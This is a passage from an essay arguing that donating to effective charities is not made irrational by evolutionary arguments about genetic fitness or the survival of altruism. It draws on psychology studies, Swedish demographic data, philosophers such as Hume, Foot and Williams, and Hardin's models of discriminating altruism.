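Some critics may suspect that concern for strangers, even if real, comes at the expense of friends and family. To test this, Amormino and colleagues asked participants to choose between giving money to their closest friend or relative and splitting it evenly between that person and someone more distant. Kidney donors split the money more often than controls did, even though this left the closest person with less. Yet the donors' closest friends and relatives did not rate the relationship significantly worse than the controls' did. The data were about three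 or four times more likely if the ratings did not differ than if they did, which is modest evidence of no difference. The donors' closest friends and relatives were also unusually generous to distant people, which may be why they didn't mind. The study included only donors who had someone close willing to take part, so it may have missed donors who had quarreled with their families.

### Effective altruists compared with kidney donors

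The donor who gives $6,000 a year to malaria prevention makes a different kind of sacrifice. *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, including Marsh, 2026) compared 119 self-identified effective altruists, 65 people who had donated an organ to a stranger, and 176 people from the general population. The effective altruists reported giving an average of 15.6 percent of their income to charity, the organ donors 10.5 percent and the general population group 3.7 percent. Giving varied widely among the effective altruists, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, so a few probably gave very large shares while many gave much less than the average.

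Organ donors and effective altruists both made more generous choices than the general population on the discounting task, and the organ donors were the more generous of the two. The two groups seem to arrive at their generosity differently. Organ donors scored higher than ordinary people on several measures of empathy. Effective altruists didn't, and they were worse than ordinary people at recognizing the emotions in written statements but better at problems where the first answer that comes to mind is wrong.

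Among effective altruists, those who scored higher on empathy were more generous on the discounting task and chose effective charities more often. Reasoning ability was also associated with choosing effective charities. This fits Vlerick's view that conscious reasoning leads people beyond what their feelings evolved to produce, though the feelings still seem to matter. The study can't establish cause. People may join the movement because they already care about strangers, or they may come to care after joining.

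In *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism*, Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2025) asked the same three groups whom they care about. Both groups of altruists expressed more concern than ordinary people for every category of people beyond friends and family, including outsiders, stigmatized people and villains. Organ donors expressed as much concern for friends and family as ordinary people did, but effective altruists expressed less than either group. So concern for strangers may go with somewhat weaker partiality toward friends and family among effective altruists, but apparently not among organ donors. A questionnaire about moral concern doesn't measure how well people treat their children, though.

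We should be careful about generalizing from these studies to all effective altruists. The participants reported their own donations, and they may be more committed than members who don't volunteer for research. The discounting task was hypothetical, and the task of choosing between charities paid out a single dollar. Effective altruists can also win the admiration of others in the movement by giving effectively. The organ donors are stronger evidence that some people want the good of strangers for its own sake.

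### Whether the concern is strong enough

The donor's gift is sensible only if the concern is also strong enough to justify the cost. Premise 3 of the motive version is that the concern isn't that strong.

Even a weak concern for strangers can justify giving, because a small amount of money can do so much good. Suppose a parent would pay up to $300,000 to save her own child's life, and that $5,000 given to malaria prevention saves a stranger's child. The gift is worth it to her if she cares at least a sixtieth as much about the stranger's child as about her own. In the example above, an ordinary adult would give up $80 for number 1 and $12, more than a seventh as much, for number 100. A child in Borno is more distant than number 100, but the gift would still be worth it even if the donor's concern for the child were nine times weaker than for number 100.

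If this is right, it is puzzling that most people give so little. Americans donate about $500 billion a year, or about 2 percent of the country's gross domestic product according to Schubert and Caviola, and most of it goes to charities that are far from the most effective. Ordinary concern for someone on another continent may be much weaker than the task suggests. Or the calculation may be wrong to assume that people care ten times as much about a gift that does ten times as much good, since a good deal of research suggests that they don't.

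### Why so much giving is poorly aimed

Schubert and Caviola describe several experiments by Jonathan Berman and others in which people chose charities much as they choose restaurants. Most participants said they would choose an investment, a phone or a medical treatment by objective measures of quality, but a charity by their feelings. In one experiment, participants learned that independent evaluators had rated arthritis research the most effective use of a donation, heart disease research second and cancer research last, but they wanted to donate in the opposite order.

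People also approve when others give according to their feelings. When Berman's team asked whether a woman named Mary should donate to a more effective charity or to one she felt more strongly about, most participants preferred the one she felt strongly about, even though they knew it would do less good. But when asked what the president of a medical research center should fund, most chose arthritis research, the more effective option. So people understand effectiveness well enough, and they expect it from someone responsible for the outcome.

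Few donors look for information that might change their minds. Schubert and Caviola cite a 2015 survey of American donors in which 38 percent had done any research before giving and only 9 percent had compared charities. In another study, just 5 of 170 people could name a charity that experts consider highly effective.

In *An evolutionary explanation for ineffective altruism*, Burum, Nowak and Hoffman (2020) argue that people evolved, genetically or culturally, to ignore how much good their gifts do because others don't reward them for doing more good. Social rewards tend to depend on behavior that is well defined and easy to observe. People can easily see that a colleague gave to charity, but few can tell whether the charity was a good one.

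Burum and colleagues ran five experiments to distinguish their explanation from the common one that large numbers are hard to grasp or that emotions don't grow with the size of a problem. If the common explanation were right, people should be just as insensitive to efficacy when they themselves stand to benefit. The first two experiments found that people were more sensitive to efficacy when helping themselves or their families than when giving to charity. The third found that observers did not reward donors for efficacy. The fourth and fifth extended the results to other behavior that is hard to observe, such as the amount someone gives.

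The comparison with families is probably the best evidence for the motive version. A father who has $100 to spend on his daughter's health wants to know which treatment works. If he gives $100 to sick strangers without wondering which treatment works, it is natural to suspect that he doesn't care much whether they recover.

I think this shows that his concern for strangers is weak and that he has other reasons for giving, but not that he has no concern for them. Burum and colleagues explain why people evolved to ignore efficacy, but a donor who ignores it may still give out of pity. The argument is also weak against the donor in our example. That donor chose malaria prevention by its cost per life saved, much as the father chooses a treatment for his daughter, and can expect little admiration for it outside a community of effective altruists.

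In a doctoral dissertation, *The Sacrifice Halo*, Nemirow (2022) reports eleven studies of what observers admire. In one, participants gave volunteers credit both for working more hours and for feeding more families. Another compared volunteers nominated for Recycler of the Month with employees nominated for Employee of the Month. Participants gave the volunteers credit for putting in more time but not the employees, whom they judged more by results. They also thought inefficient employees were less competent, but did not think this of inefficient volunteers.

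Participants in several further studies rated people who gave effectively, people who gave ineffectively and people who gave nothing. They praised people for donating, and for donating generously, even when they saw only one person. They gave extra praise for donating effectively only when they could compare donors side by side, and even then not much. These results agree with those of Burum and colleagues on efficacy but not on the amount given, which Nemirow's participants cared about. Nemirow suggests that people admire sacrifice because it is a sign of a generous character, and generous people are worth cooperating with.

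Jaeger and van Vugt (2022), in *Psychological barriers to effective altruism*, offer a broader account, tracing ineffective giving to three motives that they believe evolution gave us. Parochialism, a preference for one's own group, would explain why people prefer local causes. The desire for status would explain why they prefer gifts that others notice, and conformity why they give where their friends do. The account covers a lot, but one of these motives can be made to fit almost any pattern of giving after the fact. Burum and colleagues' account could more easily have been proved wrong, since people could have turned out to be equally careless about their families.

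The best-known explanation is probably the identifiable victim effect, in which people respond more strongly to one victim with a name, photograph or story than to many anonymous victims. Law and colleagues mention it among the reasons many scholars distrust empathy as a guide to giving. The effect may be less reliable than its fame suggests, since Maier, Wong and Feldman did not find it in 2023 when they repeated one of the classic experiments with far more participants. The case that people aim their giving poorly doesn't depend on the effect, because participants in Berman's experiments preferred the less effective cause without seeing any individual victim.

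People do care about effectiveness to some extent. Schubert and Caviola report that 90 percent of donors in a 2010 survey called it one of their main criteria. In their own experiments, most participants thought it wrong to save a small group of people when one could save the same people and others too, since that is a waste. They were more tolerant of the less effective choice when the more effective one meant helping different people. Helping malaria patients instead of cancer patients, for example, means turning the cancer patients away, and many people dislike that more than they like saving additional lives.

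People's concern for strangers also depends on whether they feel responsible for helping. Schubert and Caviola asked some participants about two charities that protect children from malaria, one of them ten times as effective as the other. Most thought that people need not give to either, and that giving to the less effective one was not wrong. Other participants considered a version of Singer's pond in which one could save either ten drowning children or a single child, but not all eleven. They thought that one had to save somebody, and they were more inclined than the first group to require the more effective choice. The best predictor of whether people felt obliged to help, and to help effectively, was whether anyone else could step in. Singer argued that the number of other possible helpers makes no moral difference, but it evidently affects how obliged people feel.

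### What moves people to give better

Telling people how much charities differ in effectiveness makes them give more effectively, but Schubert and Caviola say the effect is smaller than one might expect. Caviola and the psychologist Joshua Greene had more success in 2023 by letting donors split a gift between their favorite charity and a highly effective one. Morin's *Is Your Charity “Effective?”*, an article for fundraisers, describes the contrast behind the experiment as giving from the heart versus giving from the head. Splitting works with the attitudes Berman found instead of trying to replace them. A donor who would refuse to abandon cancer research for malaria nets may be happy to give half to each, and if the nets do many times more good per dollar, half the money achieves half of what a full switch would.

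Making people care more seems harder. In Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, ordinary adults trained in loving-kindness meditation, a practice of wishing others well. Afterwards they were no more generous on the discounting task, though they found it more difficult. The study tested only one kind of training, so it doesn't show that concern for strangers is fixed.

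Changing what people admire might do more. Nemirow's participants thought less of donors who had considered a more effective charity and rejected it, especially when the donors had known it was more effective. So if it were widely known which charities work, people who want admiration would have a reason to choose them. Schubert and Caviola think norms can change in this way, but slowly. They expect arguments to persuade mainly the few people who are already willing to help distant strangers and care about doing it effectively.

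Even these few have limited motivation. Schubert and Caviola warn that someone who tries to do good all the time may burn out and end up doing less, so they recommend habits that people can keep up. Giving a tenth of one's income could be such a habit, because the donor can set up the payment once and doesn't need to feel sympathy for malaria victims every month. Giving a tenth also leaves $54,000 a year for the people whom the donor, like nearly everyone else, cares about more.

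## Whether genetic fitness is, or should be, a person's goal

The fitness version of the objection rests on the claim that people should take as their goal what selection shaped them to do. Some of its defenders avoid arguing for this by saying that people already have that goal, whether they know it or not. If they did, a donor who sends $6,000 a year to malaria prevention would be failing by their own standard, and replying that rationality concerns means and not ends would not answer the objection. The first question is therefore whether people do have fitness as their goal.

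### What people inherited

The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in 1992 that genetic fitness is not a person's goal. In their terms, organisms are adaptation-executers, not fitness-maximizers. We inherited adaptations such as hunger, lust, jealousy and love of our children, and we act on them even in surroundings where they no longer add to our fitness.

Contraception is the usual example. In *Ethics and Sociobiology*, first published in 1982, Singer (1984) points out that evolution might have produced beings who wanted offspring but had no desire for sex as such. They would have regarded sex much as people regard peeling an orange. Humans instead want sex for its own sake, at least partly because they descend from animals that saw no connection between mating and birth, and contraceptives let them have sex without having offspring.

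A man who wanted above all to spread his genes could have dozens of children through a sperm bank with a few hours' effort, and other people would feed, house and educate them. But men are not eager to donate, and many banks pay to attract enough donors. A few men have deliberately fathered hundreds of children this way, so a person can have this goal, but hardly anyone does.

Yudkowsky (2007), in *Thou Art Godshatter*, gives two reasons why selection did not produce people who want as many descendants as possible. First, nobody had the concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, and anyone who had tried to maximize it without modern biology would have done it badly. Second, desires evolved before the ability to plan. Long before any animal could reason about distant consequences, some animals' brains rewarded them for eating fat and for mating, because these things reliably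 went with reproduction. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed.

Tooby and Cosmides doubted that any mind could have fitness itself as a goal. Yudkowsky thinks one could in principle, though it would behave strangely. It would have sex only to conceive, and would lose interest in sweets as soon as they stopped helping it to reproduce. A grandmother with such a mind would look after her grandchildren until she used more of the family's resources than she contributed, and then kill herself. Writers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, often cite humans as a case in which selection for genetic fitness produced agents with other goals.

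One objection is that this confuses how organisms behave with why. A chess program only executes instructions, yet it makes sense to say that it is trying to win, because executing them is how it tries. On this view, organisms pursue fitness by carrying out their adaptations. Biologists do get results by treating organisms as if they pursued fitness, and Low (2024), in *A Biologist's Perspective on Human Evolutionary Demography*, credits this approach with striking advances in the study of populations.

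The two descriptions are compatible, since fitness belongs to the ultimate explanation of why people have a desire, and the desire belongs to the proximate explanation of what they do. But only the proximate explanation identifies what a person aims at, as a comparison with the chess program helps to show. The program rates positions by how well they are likely to turn out, so if a move it usually plays becomes a losing one, it stops playing it. A couple using contraception keep having sex even though they know it will not lead to a child, and they chose contraception to prevent one. Someone could insist that the couple are still pursuing fitness and misjudging how, but that claim would fit a monk as well as a mother of nine, so we would learn nothing about either from it.

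People guard their partners jealously and favor their own children, as they would if their goal were genetic fitness. Inherited desires explain this behavior just as well, and they also explain why people use contraception.

### Small families in Sweden

Having a small family might still be a good way to pursue fitness. Mace notes in *When not to have another baby* that maximizing reproductive success differs from maximizing births, because an animal that reproduced as fast as it could would not do well in the real world. Parents who have two children and invest heavily in each might end up with more great-grandchildren than parents who have six and neglect them.

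The question has been contentious since 1986, when Daniel Vining challenged biologists to explain why high-status families in modern societies do not turn their extra resources into more children (Liu and Lummaa, 2013). One answer is that they do in the long run, through richer descendants. The other, associated with the anthropologist Hillard Kaplan, is that people evolved to seek wealth and status because these once led to more surviving children, and still seek them even though they no longer have that effect.

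Goodman, Koupil and Lawson (2012), in *Low fertility increases descendant socioeconomic position but reduces long-term fitness*, tested the two answers on 13,672 people born at the Uppsala University Hospital between 1915 and 1929. They traced all of these people's descendants recorded in Swedish registers up to the end of 2009. For the first generations, they compared school marks, university entrance and family income, as well as survival to age 16, marriage by age 40 and number of children.

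They also estimated each person's long-run fitness. For every living descendant, they used 2009 birth and death rates to estimate how many more children someone of the same age and sex, with the same number of children, could expect to have. They multiplied this by the descendant's relatedness to the person born in Uppsala and added up the results. For example, a grandson expected to have 0.8 more children counts as 0.25 × 0.8, or 0.2.

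Small families did help descendants get ahead. People who grew up in families of one or two children had school marks about a third of a standard deviation higher than people from families of seven or more. The gap in university entrance was nearly three times as large, and the gap in income somewhat smaller. The advantage was greatest when the parents already had high status. It faded over the generations but lasted as far as the parents' great-grandchildren. The number of children the parents had explained 2 percent of the variation in education among their children, 1.1 percent among grandchildren and 0.3 percent among great-grandchildren.

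Having a small family did not produce more descendants. Grandchildren from small families were no more likely to survive or marry than those from large ones, and they had no more children. Among people born in Uppsala, long-run fitness rose in a straight line with the number of children, even in the largest families. They had 1.7 children on average, far fewer than would have maximized their fitness. Goodman and colleagues conclude that in modern societies, making descendants successful conflicts with having many of them.

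The study covered one generation in one part of Sweden, and couples who had few children may have differed from others in ways the researchers could not measure. The estimate also leaves out help given to siblings and their families. Still, if having few children led to more descendants in the long run, the number of descendants should have levelled off or fallen at some point as the number of children rose.

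Children of high-status parents had slightly more children themselves, largely because men from poorer families were more often childless, but the grandchildren of high-status parents did not have more. So if the donor had spent the $6,000 on tutors for two children, it would probably have done more for their incomes than for the number of the donor's descendants, and a parent whose goal was genetic fitness would have more children instead.

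### Wilson's attempt to find values in biology

If fitness is not people's goal, a defender of the fitness version has to show that it should be. The best-known attempt to get values from biology is by E. O. Wilson, who made sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behavior, famous in the 1970s. In *On Human Nature* (1978), Wilson looked forward to a "biology of ethics" and named three values it would lead to: the human gene pool as a whole, diversity within that pool, and universal human rights.

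The argument for human rights starts from the fact that people are mammals. A mammal strives first for its own reproductive success and then for that of its close kin, and it cooperates with others grudgingly, to get the benefits of living in a group. An ant that could reason would think individual freedom evil. In advanced societies, power changes hands too easily for anyone to oppress others safely for long, so people, being mammals, will want to grant one another rights.

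Singer thinks this fails both as an explanation and as a justification. Humans have always been mammals, while the idea of universal rights is recent and comes from one civilization, so being mammals cannot be what made it popular. Even a correct explanation would not be a reason to accept the idea, since slavery has been popular too. Wilson also warns that oppression is dangerous to the oppressors, but people who want to oppress others could respond by finding a safer way to do it, and his argument gives them no reason to give up instead. Singer concludes that Wilson's argument is not a moral argument.

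Wilson might have answered that morality is only a bargain between groups with different interests. Singer considers this a serious position but found no argument for it in Wilson or the other sociobiologists.

Wilson's argument would not count against the donor even if it had worked. The values it recommends concern the whole species, and paying for bed nets in Borno preserves more human genetic diversity, and does more for the right to life, than paying for a larger house. To conclude that people should pursue their own genetic fitness, one has to replace concern for the human gene pool with concern for one's own genes, and Wilson offers no argument for that.

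### From "is" to "ought"

Singer's remark about slavery illustrates a gap that Hume noticed in the eighteenth century. Hume complained that writers on morality begin by describing what is true of God or human affairs, then suddenly switch from "is" to "ought" without explaining how the second kind of statement follows from the first.

Ruse (1986), in *Evolutionary Ethics*, describes how social Darwinism went wrong by deriving values from evolution. Its main author, the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, held that evolution progresses from simple to complex, that progress is good, and that people therefore ought to help it along by letting the weak fail. Ruse answers that evolution does not progress but branches in all directions. If success were the standard, gonorrhea, which thrives, would be superior to the chimpanzee, which is close to extinction. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued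 in 1903 that deriving values from nature at all was a mistake, which he called the naturalistic fallacy.

The careful version of the fitness argument does not make the leap from "is" to "ought" that Hume criticized, because its third premise explicitly contains a "should." By Hume's reasoning, its defenders still need to support that premise with more than facts about selection. Spencer tried to do this by adding that progress is good.

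Ruse's view doesn't support them either. He thinks that selection gave people a moral sense because it made them cooperate, and that morality has no foundation beyond this. Whether this should weaken anyone's moral beliefs is a separate question. But if "help strangers" has no foundation, neither does "spread your genes," which selection did not even make people believe.

### Functions

A more promising way to bridge the gap is the idea behind the comparison with hearts, that living things have natural functions that set standards for them. Most people would call an owl that cannot see in the dark defective, and they would not mean that anybody wants it to see. The philosopher Philippa Foot argued in *Natural Goodness* (2001) that moral judgments have the same form. Wolves hunt in packs, so a wolf that eats with the pack but never hunts is defective as a wolf. Humans depend on trusting one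 another's promises, so a person who breaks them is defective in a similar way, whatever that person wants. If Foot is right, some ends are better than others for human beings as such. The fitness version needs this kind of claim, which would answer the reply that reason cannot judge ends.

Foot's standard, however, is living well as a human being, which differs from leaving copies of one's genes. She held that choosing not to have children is not a defect in a human being, because the human good includes much more than the good of a plant or an animal.

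A defender of the fitness version could drop Foot's account and use a stricter biological notion of function, on which a trait's function is whatever selection preserved it for. The heart's function, in this sense, is to pump blood. But this notion applies to parts and traits because of what they contributed to their owners' survival and reproduction, and a whole person is not a part of anything in the same way. Dawkins does describe organisms as vehicles that carry genes into the next generation, which is useful but does not establish what goals a person should pursue.

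The evolved function of a trait also does not determine how its owner should use it. The evolutionary biologist George C. Williams (1988), in *Huxley's Evolution and Ethics in Sociobiological Perspective*, notes that the human hand owes much of its design to ancestors who swung from branches. People do not misuse their hands when they turn doorknobs or play the piano, and they do not misuse sympathy when it leads them to help a child in Borno.

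### Hanson and Callard on purposes

The economist Robin Hanson defends a connection between evolution and human purposes that does not depend on functions. He states it most fully in *Purposes*, an episode of Minds Almost Meeting, his podcast with the philosopher Agnes Callard. He argues that selection shapes whatever guides a creature's behavior, whether that is impulse or, in a creature that reflects, an idea of the good. So we should expect the purposes people find in themselves to be ones that lead to descendants.

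Yet people say they live for literature or beauty, or want to see the Grand Canyon. Hanson thinks such cases need explaining. Perhaps these pursuits have a hidden benefit. Stories, for example, might let people rehearse situations they later meet in life. Or perhaps people are somewhat mistaken about what they care about, and a person who loves art really cares about impressing potential mates and allies.

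Callard replies that evolution can no more have goals than a hill can. Round rocks collect at the bottom of a hill, and over time the hill may even make them rounder, but reaching the bottom was never the hill's goal or theirs. If the rocks were conscious and claimed they had been trying to get there, they would be mistaking a result for an aim. Callard also distinguishes motives, which evolution may well explain, from purposes, which involve taking something to be good.

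Hanson answers that people, unlike hills, do have goals, and that a process without goals produced them. This is true, and it means we can use evolution to predict which goals people are likely to have. But when someone's goals don't fit the prediction, the prediction is mistaken, not the person. Hanson agrees that the mismatch is large. He says that people today are nowhere near maximizing their descendants, and that Callard could have had three times as many children.

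In *On Evolved Values*, Hanson (2021) concedes still more. He predicts that after enough further evolution our descendants will consciously value having descendants, which implies that we do not yet. He also accepts that people may choose to pursue the values they have and not care about evolutionary success. He warns that tendencies like theirs will then become rarer, which, if true, supports the survival version of the objection.

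### The interests of genes and the interests of persons

Williams, who did much to establish the modern theory of natural selection, thought people should resist natural selection itself. His essay's title refers to an 1893 lecture in which the biologist Thomas Huxley said that moral progress depends on combating the evolutionary process. Williams thought Huxley had been too mild, because biologists have since learned that natural selection is "a process for maximizing short-sighted selfishness."

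One of his examples is the langur, a monkey that often lives in groups of related females with one dominant male. When a new male takes over, he may try to kill the nursing infants, because their mothers will then become fertile sooner. Selection favors the killing even though the mother loses an infant in which she has invested a great deal and the male gains only a little time. If selection set the standard for what one should do, a male langur that could reason would have no reason to blame itself for killing infants.

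Williams also makes a more direct argument. Each of us got a combination of genes that had never existed before and, identical twins aside, will never exist again. That combination matters enormously to us because it directed our development, but Williams sees "no conceivable justification" for caring how common each separate gene becomes over the coming centuries. The molecular biologist Gunther Stent objected that rebelling against one's own genes makes no sense. Williams answered that people do it whenever they dye their hair or have their tonsils out.

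Williams goes too far in the other direction when he suggests that what is natural normally ought not to be. The fact that selection favored something makes it neither good nor bad. Parental love also comes from selection, and is no worse for it. Williams's condemnation of the langur rests on his horror of infanticide, which most people share.

The psychologist Keith Stanovich made the conflict between genes and persons part of a theory of rationality in *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004). According to *Notes on The Robot's Rebellion* (2018), a reader's summary, Stanovich holds that our goals come from genes and from memes, which are ideas and habits that spread from person to person, and that both use us as vehicles. The "interests" of genes are shorthand for whatever leads to more copies of them, which can be bad for the person. Williams, for example, thinks men's higher death rates result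 partly from traits that help them compete for women. Showing that a behavior is adaptive therefore does not show that it is rational, because rationality concerns the person's goals.

A critic could reply that if memes can exploit people as genes do, effective altruism may be such a meme and the donor its victim. Williams similarly writes that, in biological terms, anyone who gives money or blood anonymously after a public appeal is as much a victim of manipulation as someone who makes sacrifices for a tyrant.

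But "victim" here means only that the donor's genes are worse off for the gift. Williams himself favors broad altruism, and thinks it lucky that people can use abilities that evolved for selfish ends to practice it. Stanovich's remedy for bad memes is to examine one's goals against one another. The summary says it is unclear exactly what this requires, but a donor who has compared charities and thought about how much to give has probably done more of it than most people who give nothing.

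### What the goal would demand

Another way to test a proposed goal is to see what else would count as failure by its standard. If the goal is genetic fitness, nearly everyone fails. The Swedes who stopped at one or two children failed, and so do priests, nuns and couples who prefer not to have children. So do parents who adopt an unrelated child, on whom they usually spend far more than $6,000 a year. Time spent on music, friendship or watching football is mostly wasted too, except when it helps attract a mate or useful allies.

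By the standard of genetic fitness, giving to charity would not be among the worst mistakes. In the example that illustrated Hamilton's rule, losing $6,000 lowered the donor's expected number of children by 0.01. Giving that much every year for forty years would lower it by 0.4. A couple who could raise a third child but choose not to have one lower theirs by 1. A man who gave to charity for forty years could make up the loss by donating to a sperm bank a few times, and he would then be more rational by this standard than a critic with two children who has never given anything away.

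Someone who holds that genetic fitness is the rational goal could accept all this and conclude that most people are irrational. That position is coherent, but it weakens the charge against effective altruism. If giving to malaria prevention is irrational only in the sense that piano lessons and family planning are, calling it irrational doesn't show anything particularly wrong with it.

The defender could also make the weaker claim that fitness is one goal among several and deserves some weight. This is more plausible, since most people want children or want their families to flourish. But the donor keeps $54,000 a year, and many people raise three children on less, so giving away a tenth of one's income doesn't mean failing to give fitness some weight.

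### Whose fitness, and when

Genetic fitness is also a less definite goal than it sounds. Biologists speak of the fitness of genes, of individuals and sometimes of groups, and these can conflict even within one body. A male house mouse with one copy of a stretch of DNA called the t haplotype passes it to most of his offspring, rather than the usual half. It spreads this way even though males with two copies are usually sterile. It is hard to say whether a mouse that wanted to promote its genes should favor the t haplotype or all the others.

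Genetic interests also conflict within families. Williams notes that a mother cat does best to wean her kittens at a certain point, while each kitten would do best if it kept nursing and its littermates stopped. The success of one's group is no more attractive as a goal, because populations win by driving others to extinction. Williams remarks that anyone who prefers this to competition between individuals is preferring systematic genocide to random murder.

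The comparison also depends on when descendants are counted. In the Swedish study, people from lower-status families had more great-grandchildren by 2009 than people from high-status families, mostly because their descendants had children younger, so more of the great-grandchildren had been born by then. High-status families had slightly higher estimated long-run fitness. Because births were below replacement on average, having children younger may only have made the family line die out sooner. Hanson acknowledges that the goal leaves open how much weight to give different kinds of descendants at different times.

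Callard also suggests that genes may no longer matter most. Someone who writes a book about Socrates is trying to pass on a culture, and in Callard's view culture has largely replaced genes as what people reproduce. If so, a donor who persuades three friends to give has done well by the standard of fitness. Hanson answers that a culture cannot last unless the people who carry it have children. This makes genes necessary but does not show that they matter most.

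Vagueness alone would not refute the goal, since happiness is hard to measure too. But defenders of fitness say they take their goal from biology, and biology does not determine which of these versions to pursue. Biologists pick a measure to suit the question they are studying. Goodman and colleagues, for instance, recommend counting the youngest generation that is complete because it gives researchers the most reliable estimate, not as advice on what to live for.

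### Ethnic groups

Some writers, including white nationalists, extend the argument from families to peoples. They say that members of an ethnic group share more genes with one another than with outsiders, and so have a "genetic interest" in the group. They see helping one's own people as a larger version of helping one's children, and sending money to another continent as a betrayal of both.

Critics reply that the argument misdescribes parental love. Parents love their children because selection favored parents who felt attached to the babies they raised, not because they noticed shared genes and came to care about them. Parents of adopted children feel the same attachment. People cannot perceive one another's genes directly, and they have no general desire to see their own genes multiply that could extend from a daughter to ten million strangers. Large groups have often relied instead on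 stories, told by rulers and religions, that persuade people to think of strangers as brothers. Such stories can include foreigners as easily as they exclude them.

A defender may correctly answer that some people are genetically closer to us than others, and that it is easy enough to say which. But relatedness in Hamilton's rule is measured against a population's average, so it depends on which population one uses. Two random members of an ethnic group are slightly related compared with the whole world, but unrelated compared with their own group. Biologists normally use the population within which individuals compete to reproduce, which for most of human history was a few neighboring communities. Within that population, selection would not have favored helping everyone equally, just as it does not favor Dawkins's universal helpers.

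Even if the relatedness were large, the argument would still need the premise that people ought to promote the genes they share with others. Anyone who accepted that premise would have to favor their own children over their people so strongly that giving a tenth of their income to a national charity would usually be irrational too. People who value their language, customs or country do not need the premise, because these things are not genes.

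## Whether altruism toward strangers is bound to die out

Hanson warns that people who don't care about evolutionary success will become rarer, and according to the survival version of the objection, this is a reason to call them irrational. A critic who argues this way has to show only that givers leave fewer children who take after them, and that a way of life is irrational if it eliminates its own followers. The critic doesn't have to claim that genetic fitness is anyone's proper goal.

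### Hardin's species of altruists

Hardin (1982), in *Discriminating Altruisms*, imagines a god who creates a species of pure altruists, animals that put serving others ahead of serving themselves. He argues that even a god could not keep the species that way, because mutation would eventually produce a slightly less altruistic animal. It would get as much help as the others but give less, so it would leave more offspring, which would do the same. Hardin allows that a few altruists might survive as rare variants. His reasoning agrees with Hamilton's rule, since help that goes to everyone reaches egoists as often as altruists.

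Hardin infers that altruism lasts only if it discriminates, and he ranks its forms by the size of the group that benefits. The ranking rises from egoism through individualism (caring for others one at a time), familialism, cronyism (loyalty to old associates), tribalism and patriotism to universalism. Universalism, which includes effective altruism, ignores kinship, acquaintance, shared values and distance.

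On this account, competition explains every form of altruism up to patriotism. Families whose members make sacrifices for one another do better than loners, and people loyal to a tribe do better than people loyal only to a smaller group. Universalism has "no competitive base to support it," because humanity as a whole has no rival and could face one only from another planet. Some recent work supports the account as far as patriotism. Galor (2026), in *Cultural Adaptation and the Uneven Emergence of Large-Scale Cooperation*, traces cooperation in large societies to conflict and social stratification.

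But Hardin's point about rivals applies to a world in which everyone is a universalist. Effective altruists are a small minority in countries that do have rivals, and a bed net protects a child however few people pay for nets. Hardin himself describes society as a mosaic, where loyalty to family succeeds in some places and individualism in others, so one form of altruism need not drive out the rest. He excludes universalists only because they lose to people who discriminate. Whether they lose depends on how much they give up, and someone who gives away a tenth of a $60,000 income is far from a pure altruist in Hardin's sense.

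Hardin also concludes that universalism is "not recommendable even as an ideal." If everyone could take food and fuel according to need, each person would judge their own needs, nobody would have a reason to hold back, and the supply would run out. This is Hardin's well-known tragedy of the commons. The donor's gift does not create a commons, however, because the donor decides how much to give and nobody else can draw on the remaining $54,000.

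Hardin also feared that the number of malnourished people would grow. He estimated it at about 800 million and asked what would happen when it reached two billion. It is now below 800 million, although the world's population has nearly doubled since he wrote, and birth rates have fallen in most poor countries as fewer children have died.

### How fast a costly trait disappears

Suppose that children always inherit the habit of giving from their parents, and that givers have 1 percent fewer children than other people. The ratio of givers to nongivers then falls by 1 percent every generation. If half the population gives at first, the ratio starts at 1. After 100 generations, or 2,500 years at 25 years a generation, it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and the share of givers is 0.37/1.37, or about 27 percent. The share would take about 11,400 years to fall to 1 percent.

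The result depends heavily on the cost:

| Fewer children than nongivers | Share after 10 generations | Share after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 49.8 percent | 47.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 47.5 percent | 27 percent |
| 5 percent | 37 percent | 0.6 percent |
| 20 percent | 10 percent | practically zero |

The last row, though it may look extreme, matches the earlier example, in which forty years of giving lowered the donor's expected number of children by 0.4, a fifth of a two-child family.

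That figure was invented, though. Hardin assumes that giving reduces the number of children a donor has but doesn't estimate by how much, and a modest gift might not reduce it at all. A couple who want two children and have $54,000 a year will probably still have two if they give, and spend a little less on each. People who start giving at fifty, or leave money in their wills, have already had their children. In the Swedish study, parents' status barely affected how many children their descendants had, which suggests that giving away a tenth of one's income makes little difference. It could still matter to a young couple who can barely afford a third child.

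The survival version does not depend on giving causing small families, because givers' share of the population will fall if they have few children for any reason. University graduates have smaller families than other people in many countries, so a movement made up mostly of graduates might leave fewer descendants even if its members gave nothing. But in that case giving would not be the cause of the decline, and a donor who stopped giving would not leave more descendants.

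### Children who differ from their parents

The table assumes that children always copy their parents, which they don't. Suppose instead that 60 percent of givers' children become givers and so do 10 percent of everyone else's, whatever mix of genes, upbringing and argument causes this. If all families are the same size, the share of givers settles at 20 percent. It then stays constant because givers' children who don't give and nongivers' children who do each make up 8 percent of the population.

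If givers have 1 percent fewer children, their share settles at 19.8 percent. Even if they have 20 percent fewer, it settles at about 17 percent. So when enough people whose parents did not give take up giving, a lower birth rate that would wipe out a fully inherited trait makes giving only a little rarer.

Imperfect inheritance does not help the movement survive unless some nongivers' children take up giving. If none did, the movement would lose two-fifths of its members' children every generation and vanish much faster than in the table. But the movement may not need many recruits. With full inheritance, if giving lowers fitness by 1 percent and half the population gives, the share of givers holds steady when one giver in 200 persuades one nongiver's child. If givers are rare, about one in 100 must do so. If giving lowers fitness by 20 percent, rare givers need one recruit for every five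 of them.

Celibate religious communities can last or die out, depending on whether they attract new members. Benedictine monks have no children, but their order has lasted for about 1,500 years because it attracts people born outside it. The Shakers, a celibate Protestant sect, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a few today because people stopped joining.

Hardin foresaw part of this reply. He imagined that parents exchanged their children at random, so that everyone grew up with foster parents and only culture determined who was loyal to family. If such loyalty is advantageous, he argued, it will spread anyway, so his argument does not depend on genes. This is right, but an idea, unlike a bloodline, can last by attracting people whose parents never held it. Hardin also thought people could safely share information with the whole world, because whoever gives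 it away still has it, and the same is true of an argument for giving.

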